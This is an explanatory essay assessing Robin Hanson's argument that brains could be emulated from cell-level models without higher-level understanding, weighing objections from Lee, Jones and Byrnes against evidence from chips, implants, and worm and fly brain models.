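# Robin Hanson's claim that brains can be emulated without being understood

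## What Hanson claims, and what "without understanding" means

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Before turning to economics, he earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which people copy human brains into computers and the copies do nearly all the work. Most of the book is about that future's wages, cities and families. It assumes that engineers could make such copies while knowing very little about how a brain thinks, as Hanson has argued since 1994.

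"Em" is Hanson's short name for a brain emulation, a computer model of one particular person's brain that behaves usefully like the original. The book defines an em as an artificial device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one human brain, and so has that person's mental habits and style. The technique is generally called whole brain emulation, and in his early writing Hanson called the result an "upload".

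The words "one particular person" matter because a new em would remember being that person a moment before the scan. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that it would therefore need some convincing that it was the em.

### Moving a program without reading it

Hanson explains the premise with an analogy from software. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan's interview with him for Scientific American, Hanson describes two ways to move a program from an old computer to a new one. One is to watch the program run, guess how it works, and write new software based on that guess. The other is to write an emulator, a program that makes the new computer behave like the old one for any software running on it. The old program then runs unchanged, even if the person who moved it has never read its code.

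On this account, copying a brain is the second method, which Hanson calls porting. He first used the comparison in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay for the magazine Extropy. There he likened the first method, writing a new version from scratch, to the approach of artificial intelligence research. He also attached a condition that his later, shorter versions tend to leave out: a person who ports a program without understanding it must still know the programming language its authors used.

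The proviso matters a great deal. Someone who writes an emulator for an old computer has to know every instruction the old processor could carry out and exactly what each one did to the machine's memory. Without that knowledge, the old program is just a long string of numbers. The programmer can ignore what the program is for and why it issues its instructions in the order it does. So the method needs a rather complete understanding, but only of the small operations from which the program is built.

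For a brain, the counterpart of the language is a set of rules for how its small parts respond to one another. Hanson has chosen different parts at different times. The 1994 essay allows for synapses (the junctions between neurons), whole cells or clusters of cells. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, refers to the pieces of each neuron, such as its dendrites, axons and synapses. In later talks and interviews he speaks of types of brain cell. The choice greatly affects how hard emulation would be, but the form of the argument stays the same.

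The technology writer Timothy B. Lee objected to Hanson's word "porting", among other things. Lee (2011) points out in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that programmers who port software from Windows to a Mac modify it, which requires understanding it in some detail. Running an old program unmodified is called emulation. Lee is right about the usage, and "emulation" fits Hanson's own description of the emulator better than "porting" does, but the correction does not refute Hanson's claim. Lee's larger objection is that emulating a brain is also impossible, because emulation works only on machines that people designed to a specification.

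### What an em would take

Hanson (2012) said in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, that emulating a brain requires good enough computers, scans and cell models. He has repeated this list with little change since. He thinks none of the three is good enough yet, but that all of them probably will be within about a century.

The computers that run the model have to be cheap, fast and parallel, meaning that they do many calculations at once, as the cells of a brain do. Their price also determines whether ems matter economically. An em that cost a billion dollars an hour to run would prove Hanson's technical premise, but it wouldn't displace any workers.

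A scan supplies the facts about one individual. It has to record, in fine spatial and chemical detail, where each cell is, what type it is, and which other cells it connects to.

The cell models supply what is common to everybody. Each is a rule for how one type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. If experience leaves its traces in the brain by changing the state of cells and their connections, then an em whose cell models got the outgoing signals right and the internal changes wrong could hold a conversation for a while but would not learn from it.

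The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the same distinction between scanning and "functionalization", which means knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. It compares a scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers produced by training, which do nothing without rules for using them.

A little notation shows how the pieces fit. Take a cell of type $k$ with internal state $s$, receiving signals $x$. Its cell model is a function $f_k$ that gives the cell's next state $s'$ and its outgoing signals $y$:

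$$(s', y) = f_k(s, x)$$

The engineers use the scan to find the type $k$ of every cell, its starting state $s$, and which cells' outputs $y$ feed into which cells' inputs $x$ (the wiring). The computer then applies the functions repeatedly. If each function is accurate enough and the wiring is right, the whole model should respond to sights and sounds as the original brain would. If it had artificial eyes, ears and hands, people could talk to it and give it work.

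The procedure doesn't refer to vision, memory or language, and nobody has to know which cells take part in them. Researchers have to work out only one function per cell type, and a human brain has very few cell types compared with its tens of billions of neurons. Any effort the method saves comes from this difference.

### Which kind of understanding

Horgan asked Hanson why anyone should think engineers can emulate brains when scientists can't explain them. Hanson replied that explaining "isn't all or nothing".

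The lowest level is knowledge of how each type of cell handles signals, including what makes it fire and how its response changes with use. The middle level is knowledge of how circuits compute, for example how some thousands of connected cells in the visual system pick out the edge of an object. The highest level is knowledge of how the whole brain thinks, such as how it plans a journey or follows an argument. Hanson separates only the lowest level from everything higher. Splitting the higher part in two is still useful, because a reader might agree with him that nobody needs a grand theory of thought and yet assume that an engineer would have to know what the circuits are doing.

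Hanson claims that an engineer could emulate a brain without understanding how it works at higher levels. In his 1994 essay, the makers of an upload know almost nothing about the brain except at "the lowest levels of organization." More than two decades later, he told Horgan that it is enough to understand how each cell type processes signals, without knowing why that works at higher levels.

The book also assumes that brains remain poorly understood even after ems are common, so nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Hanson calls ems black boxes. Their owners can switch them on and off, copy them, erase them, and run them faster or slower, but cannot take the music out of one mind and combine it with another mind's memory of a Christmas holiday. Much of the social forecasting depends on this assumption, because engineers who understood the circuits could edit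 ems into something less human, and Hanson's predictions rely on what social scientists know about humans.

Lee thought Hanson had changed his position on this point. In an interview on the podcast EconTalk, Lee said, Hanson had seemed to claim that one could scan the neurons and move them to silicon without a detailed understanding of the brain. Then, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a blog post answering Lee, Hanson wrote of identifying the brain's key signals and how each part maps its inputs to its outputs. Lee took this to mean working out higher-level functions, and therefore understanding the brain. Hanson added a reply to the post, saying that no understanding is needed "beyond having decent models of each cell type as a signal processor."

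The record mostly supports Hanson here. In his 1994 essay, seventeen years before Lee's complaint, he already said that emulation needs a good model of how each small unit changes as it interacts with others. The mappings in the blog post are also for the system's parts, not for the whole. But Lee has a point, because "without understanding" is a poor summary of a method that needs a working model of every type of cell in the brain. A fairer summary would be "without understanding anything above the level of the cell", though that still leaves open how hard the cells will be to model.

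### Good enough for a job

Hanson told George Dvorsky in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that a good enough scan and good enough cell models guarantee an em that responds to any input just as the original brain would. That is nearly true by definition, since a model that behaved differently would not have been good enough. Two further claims are substantive: that engineers can reach "good enough" by studying cells, and that "good enough" falls well short of perfect.

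Hanson has been fairly specific about how far an emulation can fall short of an exact copy. In the 1994 essay, he asked for the same general behaviour at a high level, without every detail. In the reply to Lee, he based the standard on the labour market. His main claim, he wrote, is that emulation will let machines replace people in nearly all of the world's economic activity. Ems that worked about as well as "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough for that, and "we don't need exact replicas." The em's senses and limbs can be cruder still. In the 1994 essay, he suggested that an early upload with rough artificial fingers and eyes or ears could support itself by writing novels or doing mathematics.

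This standard is lower than the functional equivalence that Lee was attacking. It is also lower than the standard that matters to someone who hopes to survive death by becoming an em. An employer would not care if a contract lawyer's em had lost her taste for jazz, but the lawyer and her husband might.

This is still not a low standard. Hanson expected that most "proto-uploads", brain models that are nearly right but get something important wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would go mad or attempt suicide. A useful worker has to stay sane and keep learning for years, and a model that passed for the original in a ten-minute conversation could still fail badly at that.

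The standard concerns what an em does, so Hanson can leave aside what it feels. In the 1994 essay he grants that some people will doubt whether a brain model feels anything, but answers that it must act as if it does, because it acts like the original. He told io9 that an em would argue as well as its original that it is conscious and deserves moral consideration. In his talks he calls consciousness and personal identity fascinating questions, then declines to discuss them. In the 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum he answered yes to the question whether such machines might be conscious, but his claim about emulation does not depend on that answer. A reader who is sure that no computer could ever feel anything can still accept everything he says about how to build an em and what work it could do.

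### A chip that people copied and could not explain

An example Hanson does not use separates copying from understanding more clearly than his own analogy does. The MOS 6502 is a processor from 1975 that powered early home computers and, in a cut-down version, the Atari 2600 games console. Around 2010, a small group of enthusiasts called the Visual 6502 project stripped the packaging from one of these chips, photographed its surface through a microscope, and traced every wire and transistor from the pictures. They then simulated the chip transistor by transistor, and the simulation ran the console's games.

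The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used that simulation in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour. They had a complete wiring diagram and the state of each of 3,510 transistors at every moment, which is better data than any neuroscientist has had for an animal. Using standard methods from neuroscience, they disabled transistors one at a time to see which games would no longer start, looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and searched the recordings for statistical patterns. Some transistors mattered for only one game. These transistors perform a simple operation, such as a step in adding two numbers, that the other games did not need in the same way, but a careless analyst might have concluded that some were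 specific to Donkey Kong. The methods revealed plenty of structure but not how the processor works, which computer engineers already know.

So a copy can run correctly even if the available methods fail to explain it, even with access to all of it. Hanson's claim requires that people can copy a system's lowest level without understanding the higher ones, and the 6502 shows that this is possible for a real information-processing device.

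The example gives less support to the idea that the same approach will work for brains. The people who simulated the chip already knew, before they photographed it, what a transistor does. In the 6502 it acts as a switch, with the voltage on one terminal deciding whether current can pass between two others. Roughly one rule was enough for the whole chip, whereas a brain would need a separate rule for every type of cell. They also had no memories to recover, because the games came on cartridges, as separate files, and the chip could start each one from a blank state. In a brain, the "program" is in the wiring and the condition of the cells, so the scan has to capture it.

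So simple a rule was enough because the chip's designers had made sure that only the transistors' switching would matter. A real transistor also has a temperature, stray currents and small flaws in its crystal, but the simulation could ignore nearly all such details. Nobody designed neurons this way, so Lee thinks the brain will allow no comparable shortcut.

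## Why Hanson expects brain cells to have simple models

Hanson thinks evolution gave brain cells much the same shortcut that the 6502's designers gave its transistors, because a device that handles signals can't work reliably without it. He made this argument in his 2011 reply to Lee, and more fully in *The Age of Em*. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes the fuller version at length, and then disputes it, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023).

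### From signals to simple cells

The argument has four steps:

1. Brains evolved to process signals. Hanson calls something a signal processor if people designed it, or evolution shaped it, to keep a certain relation between its inputs and its outputs.
2. Every known signal processor has vastly more degrees of freedom (the independent quantities needed to state its full physical condition) than it has signals. It can work only if something shields the few quantities that carry signals from all the others. Hanson calls this shielding decoupling.
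3. Each part of a brain therefore has a description in terms of signals that is much simpler than its physics.
4. A model that reproduces those signals, and the way each part maps inputs to outputs, will reproduce what the brain does, provided it is accurate enough.

A pocket calculator is an everyday example of decoupling. It gives the same sum on a warm day as on a cold one, although its atoms move differently.

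The cell model introduced earlier was a function $f_k(s, x)$ of the cell's internal state $s$ and its incoming signals $x$. Let $z$ stand for every other physical quantity in the cell, down to the position of each water molecule. Strictly, the cell's next state $s'$ and its output $y$ depend on everything:

$$(s', y) = F_k(s, x, z)$$

If the cell is decoupled, $F_k$ gives nearly the same output for any ordinary value of $z$, so the engineer can drop $z$ and use $f_k$. Hanson allows an exception for signal processors that use random noise and so benefit from a link to some random physical quantity. This link is harmless for emulation if any other source of noise would work as well.

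In 1994 Hanson used a weaker argument. He wrote that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, that brain states are stable against small disturbances, and that these facts "should ensure that such a model exists, though it may be hard to find." In a footnote he dismissed the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that non-local effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain. But finite, local physics also governs thunderstorms, and nobody infers from this that a thunderstorm has a simple model. Stability helps more, since it means that small errors need not ruin the model, but it doesn't show how many quantities the model has to include. The decoupling argument is meant to show that only a few are needed.

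Even a small fraction of a cell's degrees of freedom could be a large number, though. A typical human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms. If one in a million of its degrees of freedom carried signals, the cell model would still have to track at least a hundred million numbers, and there are tens of billions of neurons. Hanson grants that nobody knows how many signal quantities a brain has, and that emulation gets harder as the number rises. So even if his argument is sound, the cell models could still be very complicated.

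### Storms and proteins

Lee's first objection is that only designed machines, such as computers, come with a specification of what an emulator must copy and what it can ignore. With a brain, the modeller has to guess. Lee expects every guess to leave out something that affects behaviour, and the small errors to compound, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

Hanson replies that natural selection was a kind of designer for brains. Over millions of years, it put heavy pressure on them to perform particular functions, whereas storms were never selected for turning certain inputs into certain outputs. I think he is clearly right that brains evolved to process signals, and that this sets them apart from the weather. Decoupling implies that an emulation has to copy far fewer quantities than the full physics includes, but evolution left no specification of those quantities, so researchers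 still have to find out what they are.

In a chaotic system, a small error $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, where $t$ is time and $\lambda$ sets the speed of growth, so better measurement helps little. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

A commenter on Lee's post, Dan, pointed out that this limits forecasting but not modelling. The atmosphere amplifies tiny differences, and so does a good model of it. Forecasters run their model ten times from slightly different starting points, and if it snows over Peoria in three of the runs, they announce a 30% chance of snow. The same kind of model reproduces the climate quite well. Similarly, a model could behave like a brain even if nobody ever manages to predict what a particular person will do in a doubtful case. Lee later conceded that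 people had largely good reasons for disliking the weather example. He explained that he had focused on prediction because Hanson did so in the EconTalk interview that Lee was criticising.

For Hanson's economic purpose, an em only has to behave as the original person typically would. An employer needs the em of a contract lawyer to draft the sort of sentence she would write, even if it isn't the exact sentence she would have written that afternoon.

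Lee's worry seems to me much stronger for learning, because a brain stores the effects of its own activity. If the rule by which a model cell strengthens its connections were slightly wrong in the same direction every time, the em's habits and memories would drift for as long as it ran, so its "climate" would change too.

Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* used protein folding as its example instead of the weather. Biologists know the sequence of units in a protein and the chemistry by which they interact, but finding the folded shape is, in general, NP-hard: no known method solves the hardest cases in a reasonable time when the proteins are long. Lee thought that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. He inferred that a brain might take too much computation to simulate, even with a perfect scan and perfect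 knowledge of neurons. Hanson answered, as before, that protein folding did not evolve to process signals, so it has no reason to be decoupled.

Lee's forecast failed nine years later, in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large library of known structures, without simulating the folding atom by atom, so its success doesn't refute Lee's more general point that knowing the parts and the rules doesn't necessarily give anyone an efficient way to predict the whole.

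That point weakens the case for brain emulation less than it seems to, because folding, as Lee describes it, is a search for the best arrangement among an enormous number. A computer running a brain model updates each cell, passes the signals on, and repeats, with no search. In the passage that Byrnes quotes, Hanson says the computation needed for a whole brain grows in proportion to the computation needed for its cells, which is about right for a forward simulation. Whether the total is feasible then depends on how much computation each cell takes, so the dispute is again about how simple cells are.

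AlphaFold also suggests a method that neither man had in mind. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes recording a mouse and its surroundings in great detail and training an artificial neural network to behave like the mouse. Brain scans would later help predict the settings of such a network. If this worked, it would need even less neuroscience than Hanson's method, since nobody would have to model individual cells.

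### If the molecule is the basic unit

The physicist Richard Jones argues against simple cell models in more detail in *Your mind will not be uploaded* (2014). He compares the brain with the processor in a mobile phone. No two of these chips are identical atom by atom, and nobody could simulate one at the level of quantum mechanics. Engineers can still predict what a chip will do because they gave its circuit elements clear thresholds, so a wide range of atomic arrangements produces the same ones and zeros. Jones calls this separation between the chip's digital operation and its atomic details a digital abstraction layer. He sees no reason for a brain to have one, since nobody designed it that way.

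Jones claims that the basic unit of biological computing is the molecule. A protein can act as a logic gate, because the presence or absence of one chemical changes its shape, which determines whether it produces another. Single-celled organisms use networks of such proteins to steer. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical signalling. Ion channels open, neurotransmitters are released and synapses strengthen because proteins change shape. Jones concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules, which is beyond any foreseeable computer.

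Hanson, in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, calls this "generic skepticism". He says that evolution does design, and that its designs are modular: bodies have organs, and cells have compartments with distinct jobs. People have built working replacements for several organs without modelling their molecules, even though one could also say of bones, muscles and lungs that everything in them comes down to molecules. Jones had also objected that brain activity keeps remodelling the brain. Hanson answers that some chips can be rewired by their own signals, namely field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a user can change after manufacture.

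Hanson is right that a brain cell can be made of molecules and still have a simple model. The force of a muscle comes from vast numbers of protein motors, and a short equation describes it well, because the motors all do the same thing and their differences average out. But Jones gives a reason to think synapses are different. The equation for a synapse has parameters that vary from one synapse to the next and change in response to the information passing through. These differences can't be averaged out, because they record what a person has learned. Without a molecular account, Jones says, someone would have to measure the parameters at each synapse.

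Jones's evidence therefore shows that the state $s$ in a cell model may be long and that much of it may be chemical, but not that $s$ has to include every molecule. Hanson partly accepts Jones's point, since he already asks for scans with chemical detail. The FPGA example is a weaker reply. It shows that a device can rewire itself and remain easy to emulate, but an FPGA changes its wiring by storing new ones and zeros, so it has the kind of digital layer that Jones says the brain lacks.

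Jones also stresses that molecules jostle at random, so a brain isn't deterministic. Hanson says randomness is easy to emulate. He is right for an em that only has to be good enough for a job, and Jones himself describes how a simulation would use a pseudo-random number generator. Randomness matters more for Jones's own standard, which is a simulation that accurately predicts one individual's future behaviour. Jones speculates, "only very tentatively", that quantum effects might rule this out in principle.

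### A circuit that used its flaws

The hardest case for the second step of Hanson's argument, that signal processors must be decoupled, is a circuit evolved on an FPGA. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a computer program to evolve the circuit, which had to tell a low tone from a high one using 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. The program tested a population of random designs on the physical chip, bred new designs from the best ones with small mutations, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

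The winning circuit did the job perfectly. But a few of its cells had no connection through which they could influence the output, and when Thompson fixed those cells at a constant value, the circuit got worse. These cells were affecting the others through some stray physical route that a chip designer would ignore. The circuit also did worse on a different patch of the same chip, and it was reliable only over the range of temperatures in which it had evolved.

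So selection can produce a working signal processor that depends on physical details engineers expect not to matter. An emulator written from the chip's specification would have failed on this circuit because the specification omits the stray effects.

Brains evolved under conditions that should favour more robust designs than Thompson's first circuit, which only had to work on one piece of silicon. Genes have to build a working brain in every new body, from somewhat different cells each time, and that brain has to keep working through fevers and injuries. When Thompson later tested candidate circuits on several chips at different temperatures, the circuits that evolved were much more robust.

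Yet this kind of selection protects a brain only against things that vary unpredictably. If a side effect is present in every brain and always works the same way, there is no selection pressure to suppress it, and brains may evolve to use it. Byrnes gives the example of certain neurons in the hypothalamus. While a mother is suckling, they fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes milk flow. These neurons are not linked by synapses or electrical junctions. According to a 2008 model by the physiologist Gareth Leng's group, they coordinate partly by releasing oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as a neuron's inputs. The chemicals then spread through the surrounding fluid.

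Hanson could fairly reply that the drifting oxytocin is a signal, so the model should include it. But if anything that turns out to matter counts as a signal, brains are almost certainly decoupled from whatever is left. An engineer then can't use the claim of decoupling to work out where to look or how much there is to find, and whether cells are simple becomes an empirical bet.

The same example is the best support for Lee's remaining objection, that finding the key signals amounts to understanding the brain. Researchers took about twenty years to explain the oxytocin pulses, though they knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Byrnes argues that people who don't know what a circuit is for will do worse, because they can't tell whether their model has left out something important.

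I think this is half right. Researchers can test whether a chemical affects a cell's output by changing the chemical and watching the cell, without a theory of the circuit. They can also compare a model's behaviour with an animal's without being able to explain either. But there are far too many possible tests to run them all, and researchers who know what a circuit does can better choose which to try first. Understanding the higher levels may not be strictly necessary, but the work may still be hopelessly slow without it.

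### What a drunk can still do

Hanson has some direct evidence that brains tolerate interference. People keep functioning after a knock on the head and on moderate doses of drugs, including drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters, the chemicals neurons use to signal to one another. Hanson says people can still do most of what most jobs require.

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum draws nearly the opposite lesson from drugs. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, excited or calm, probably without altering which neurons connect to which. So a map of the connections leaves out something that matters to the mind. He cites a review which found that in the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond) act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Mandelbaum argues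 that if the details that matter lie below the level of the neuron, emulation loses its main attraction, which was that people wouldn't have to know so much.

The two readings are compatible. Drugs show that a model must include chemical levels, but mild drugs show that those levels needn't be exactly right. Hanson's cell models already allow for chemistry, so Mandelbaum's point is mainly an objection to the view that a wiring map is enough.

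Still, the evidence that brains tolerate disturbance is weaker than it looks. Drugs are called "mild" because people can still function on them, but a tenth of a milligram of LSD can make someone useless at work for most of a day. A knock on the head tests whether brain signals are shielded from mechanical shock, but it is little evidence about chemistry. Both kinds of disturbance also usually pass, and the intact brain recovers, whereas an em with faulty cell models would permanently have the fault in every cell of that type.

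### Artificial ears and eyes

Hanson's favourite evidence is artificial ears. In 2011 he wrote that 200,000 people with them were proving his point daily, and that artificial eyes would soon do the same.

By 2022 surgeons had fitted about a million cochlear implants. The device splits sound into bands of pitch and sends pulses to electrodes in the inner ear, typically between 12 and 22 of them, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. In a healthy ear, roughly 3,500 hair cells stimulate the nerve. Most adults who get an implant after learning to speak can follow conversation in a quiet room, though noisy places and music remain difficult. As decoupling would lead one to expect, a couple of dozen channels can evidently substitute for a very complicated organ.

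Progress on artificial eyes has been slower. In a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025, surgeons placed a two-millimetre chip under the retinas of people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart. The chip takes over from dead light-sensing cells and passes its signals to the surviving retinal cells, which process them as before. It gives fairly coarse, black-and-white vision.

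Lee has a strong objection to this evidence. Nobody made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one and copying its cells. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a device that does the ear's job differently. The implant supports Hanson's claim that few quantities matter, but engineers made it by working out what the ear is for and building something else to do that job, which is the approach Hanson says brains don't need. The same is true of the other replaced organs he mentions.

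These implants also connect to a living brain, which can adjust to their signals. Speech through a new cochlear implant often sounds strange or unintelligible, and becomes clearer over months as the user's brain adjusts. An em's brain could adjust to bad artificial ears in this way only if its model cells already learned as real ones do.

Sensory implants provide the least evidence about learning, because an ear's task hardly changes from day to day, while a cell in the cortex may respond differently today because of something that happened this morning. Byrnes gives the example of an animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food and avoids that food afterwards. The animal won't avoid the food if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. Researchers traced this to neurons in the insular cortex, where a new taste sets off two chemical processes that begin 15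 to 30 minutes later. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A cell model based on a few seconds of recording would miss both, and the cell's later response to nausea would look like noise.

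## How much the scan and the cell models must capture

Hanson says the scan must record the position, type and connections of every cell, and enough chemistry to set its starting state. That might require a lot of chemical detail, since the neurons behind taste aversion have chemical processes that last for hours.

### Eleven levels of detail

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, held a workshop on what brain emulation would require. Hanson took part. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussion into a roadmap with eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain. Level 1 represents what the brain computes and ignores its cells, while level 11 includes quantum interactions inside molecules. Most of the argument is about the middle of the scale:

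| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Also when each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
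| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and the activity of genes |

The consensus in an informal poll was that emulation would need a model between level 4 and level 6 and a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. (The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.) Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9, where the model tracks the states and positions of protein complexes. If Jones's objection about molecules is right, emulation would need at least that much detail.

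Hanson's claim requires only that some level coarser than atoms be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, and it closely resembles Hanson's decoupling. But an em that works at a job has to keep its original's skills and go on learning for years, which narrows the choice of level. John Fiala, who proposed the levels at the workshop, thought level 4 was the least that could capture what is specific to one brain. He expected that fully capturing ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and adaptation by proteins would take level 6 or finer. Hanson's em therefore probably needs level 5 or 6, which fits his request for chemical detail.

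Sandberg and Bostrom mostly agree with Hanson that brains can be emulated without being understood, but they say emulation requires some knowledge of function. Researchers need theories to tell which data are relevant and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to check whether a simulation is working.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In the notation used earlier, a connectome shows where each cell's output $y$ goes. It reveals part of the starting state $s$ but almost nothing about the function $f_k$.

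Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing connectomes, show the location and size of synapses but not how much a signal at each one changes the receiving cell's voltage. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that these microscopes also reveal little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Those receptors and channels determine how strong a synapse is and how readily the cell fires.

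Hormones and neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules that neurons release as signals) can spread through body fluids, so a map of the connections between neurons doesn't show their routes. In the worm *C. elegans*, biologists have matched 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the anatomy, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

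A connectome also records only the connections an animal had when it died, not the rules by which later experience would have changed them.

Like Mandelbaum's point about drugs, these gaps count against relying on a wiring map alone. Hanson also uses cell models, and the gaps mean that his proposal depends mostly on them.

### The size of one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London estimated how complicated one such model must be in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They fed random patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a large neuron in a rat's cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model cell would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it closely. When the researchers removed one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the model cell, a single hidden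 layer was enough.

This result supports Hanson's claim in one respect, because the networks learned the cell's rule from examples without anyone having to explain it. But the cell was itself a computer model, so the researchers could generate as much training data as they wanted. They couldn't do this with a living neuron, because nobody can separately control thousands of its synapses. The model's synapses also had fixed strengths, so the networks learned how the cell fires but not how it changes with experience.

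The usual difficulty is getting enough data to set a model's parameters. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), a detailed model of a single neuron can easily have 50,000 of them. Recordings often can't determine them all, and several incompatible settings fit equally well. A model with the wrong settings might match every recording and still behave incorrectly in untested conditions.

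Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation partly for this reason. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the person would remember the event or report that it couldn't. On this definition, engineers could build an emulation of a brain out of simulations of its cells, which is roughly what Hanson proposes.

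### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after a project of about fifteen years in which they traced neurons by hand through printed micrographs. They found roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes that a simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as the real animal would, and should keep behaving like a worm over time. Nobody has yet used the wiring diagram to build a simulation that meets this standard.

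The volunteer-driven OpenWorm project, begun in 2011, joined a model nervous system to a simulated body. Its developers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they inferred other values from related channels in other species. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, also feeds what the body senses back to the neurons. It models 136 neurons in fine detail and moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical that attracts it. But its developers checked their cell models against recordings from only five neurons, then adjusted the synapses until activity across the network resembled that of living worms. Schons admires both projects but compares today's digital animals to a disappointing zoo where "even the worm can't really crawl."

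The wiring diagram was also imperfect. White's team pieced it together from several animals, including a larva and a male, and later work found that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. But researchers know less about the cells than about the wiring. Most of the worm's neurons seem to pass on graded voltages instead of firing spikes, and the most precise way to measure these voltages works on one or a few cells at a time in a dissected, immobilised animal. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) points out that the data on wiring, gene activity and neural signals also come from different worms, and the datasets are too small for a model of the whole animal. No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

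More recordings of ordinary activity wouldn't quickly make up for this. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend they found continued, predicting roughly two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Critics of emulation often cite the worm, but Hanson can fairly answer that nobody has carried out his method on it, because nobody has measured how every type of cell responds to its inputs. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed making these measurements by stimulating the neurons systematically, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

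The worm is also an unfavourable case for Hanson because its 302 neurons fall into 118 classes. Each cell model would serve two or three neurons on average, while one model of a human cell type might serve millions. Still, if researchers don't have working models for 118 types of cell after forty years, modelling cells takes much more work than Hanson's "only" implies.

### One rule for a whole fly brain

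A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers published a complete wiring diagram of one in 2024. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it to test a much cruder version of Hanson's method. They gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same rule:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

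Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $g_i$ is the input it has recently received. The voltage leaks back towards its resting value, $V_{\text{rest}} = -52$ millivolts, over a time $T$ of 20 milliseconds. The input fades over a time $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron it connects to then receives an input of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, positive if the firing neuron excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them.

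The researchers tuned only one number, the 0.275. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a particular motor neuron, which helps extend the fly's proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took the other constants from earlier work. A computer program had predicted each neuron's transmitter, which determined whether its signals were positive or negative.

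They stimulated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. In many of these experiments, they used light to switch the same neurons on or off. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% matched the experimental results.

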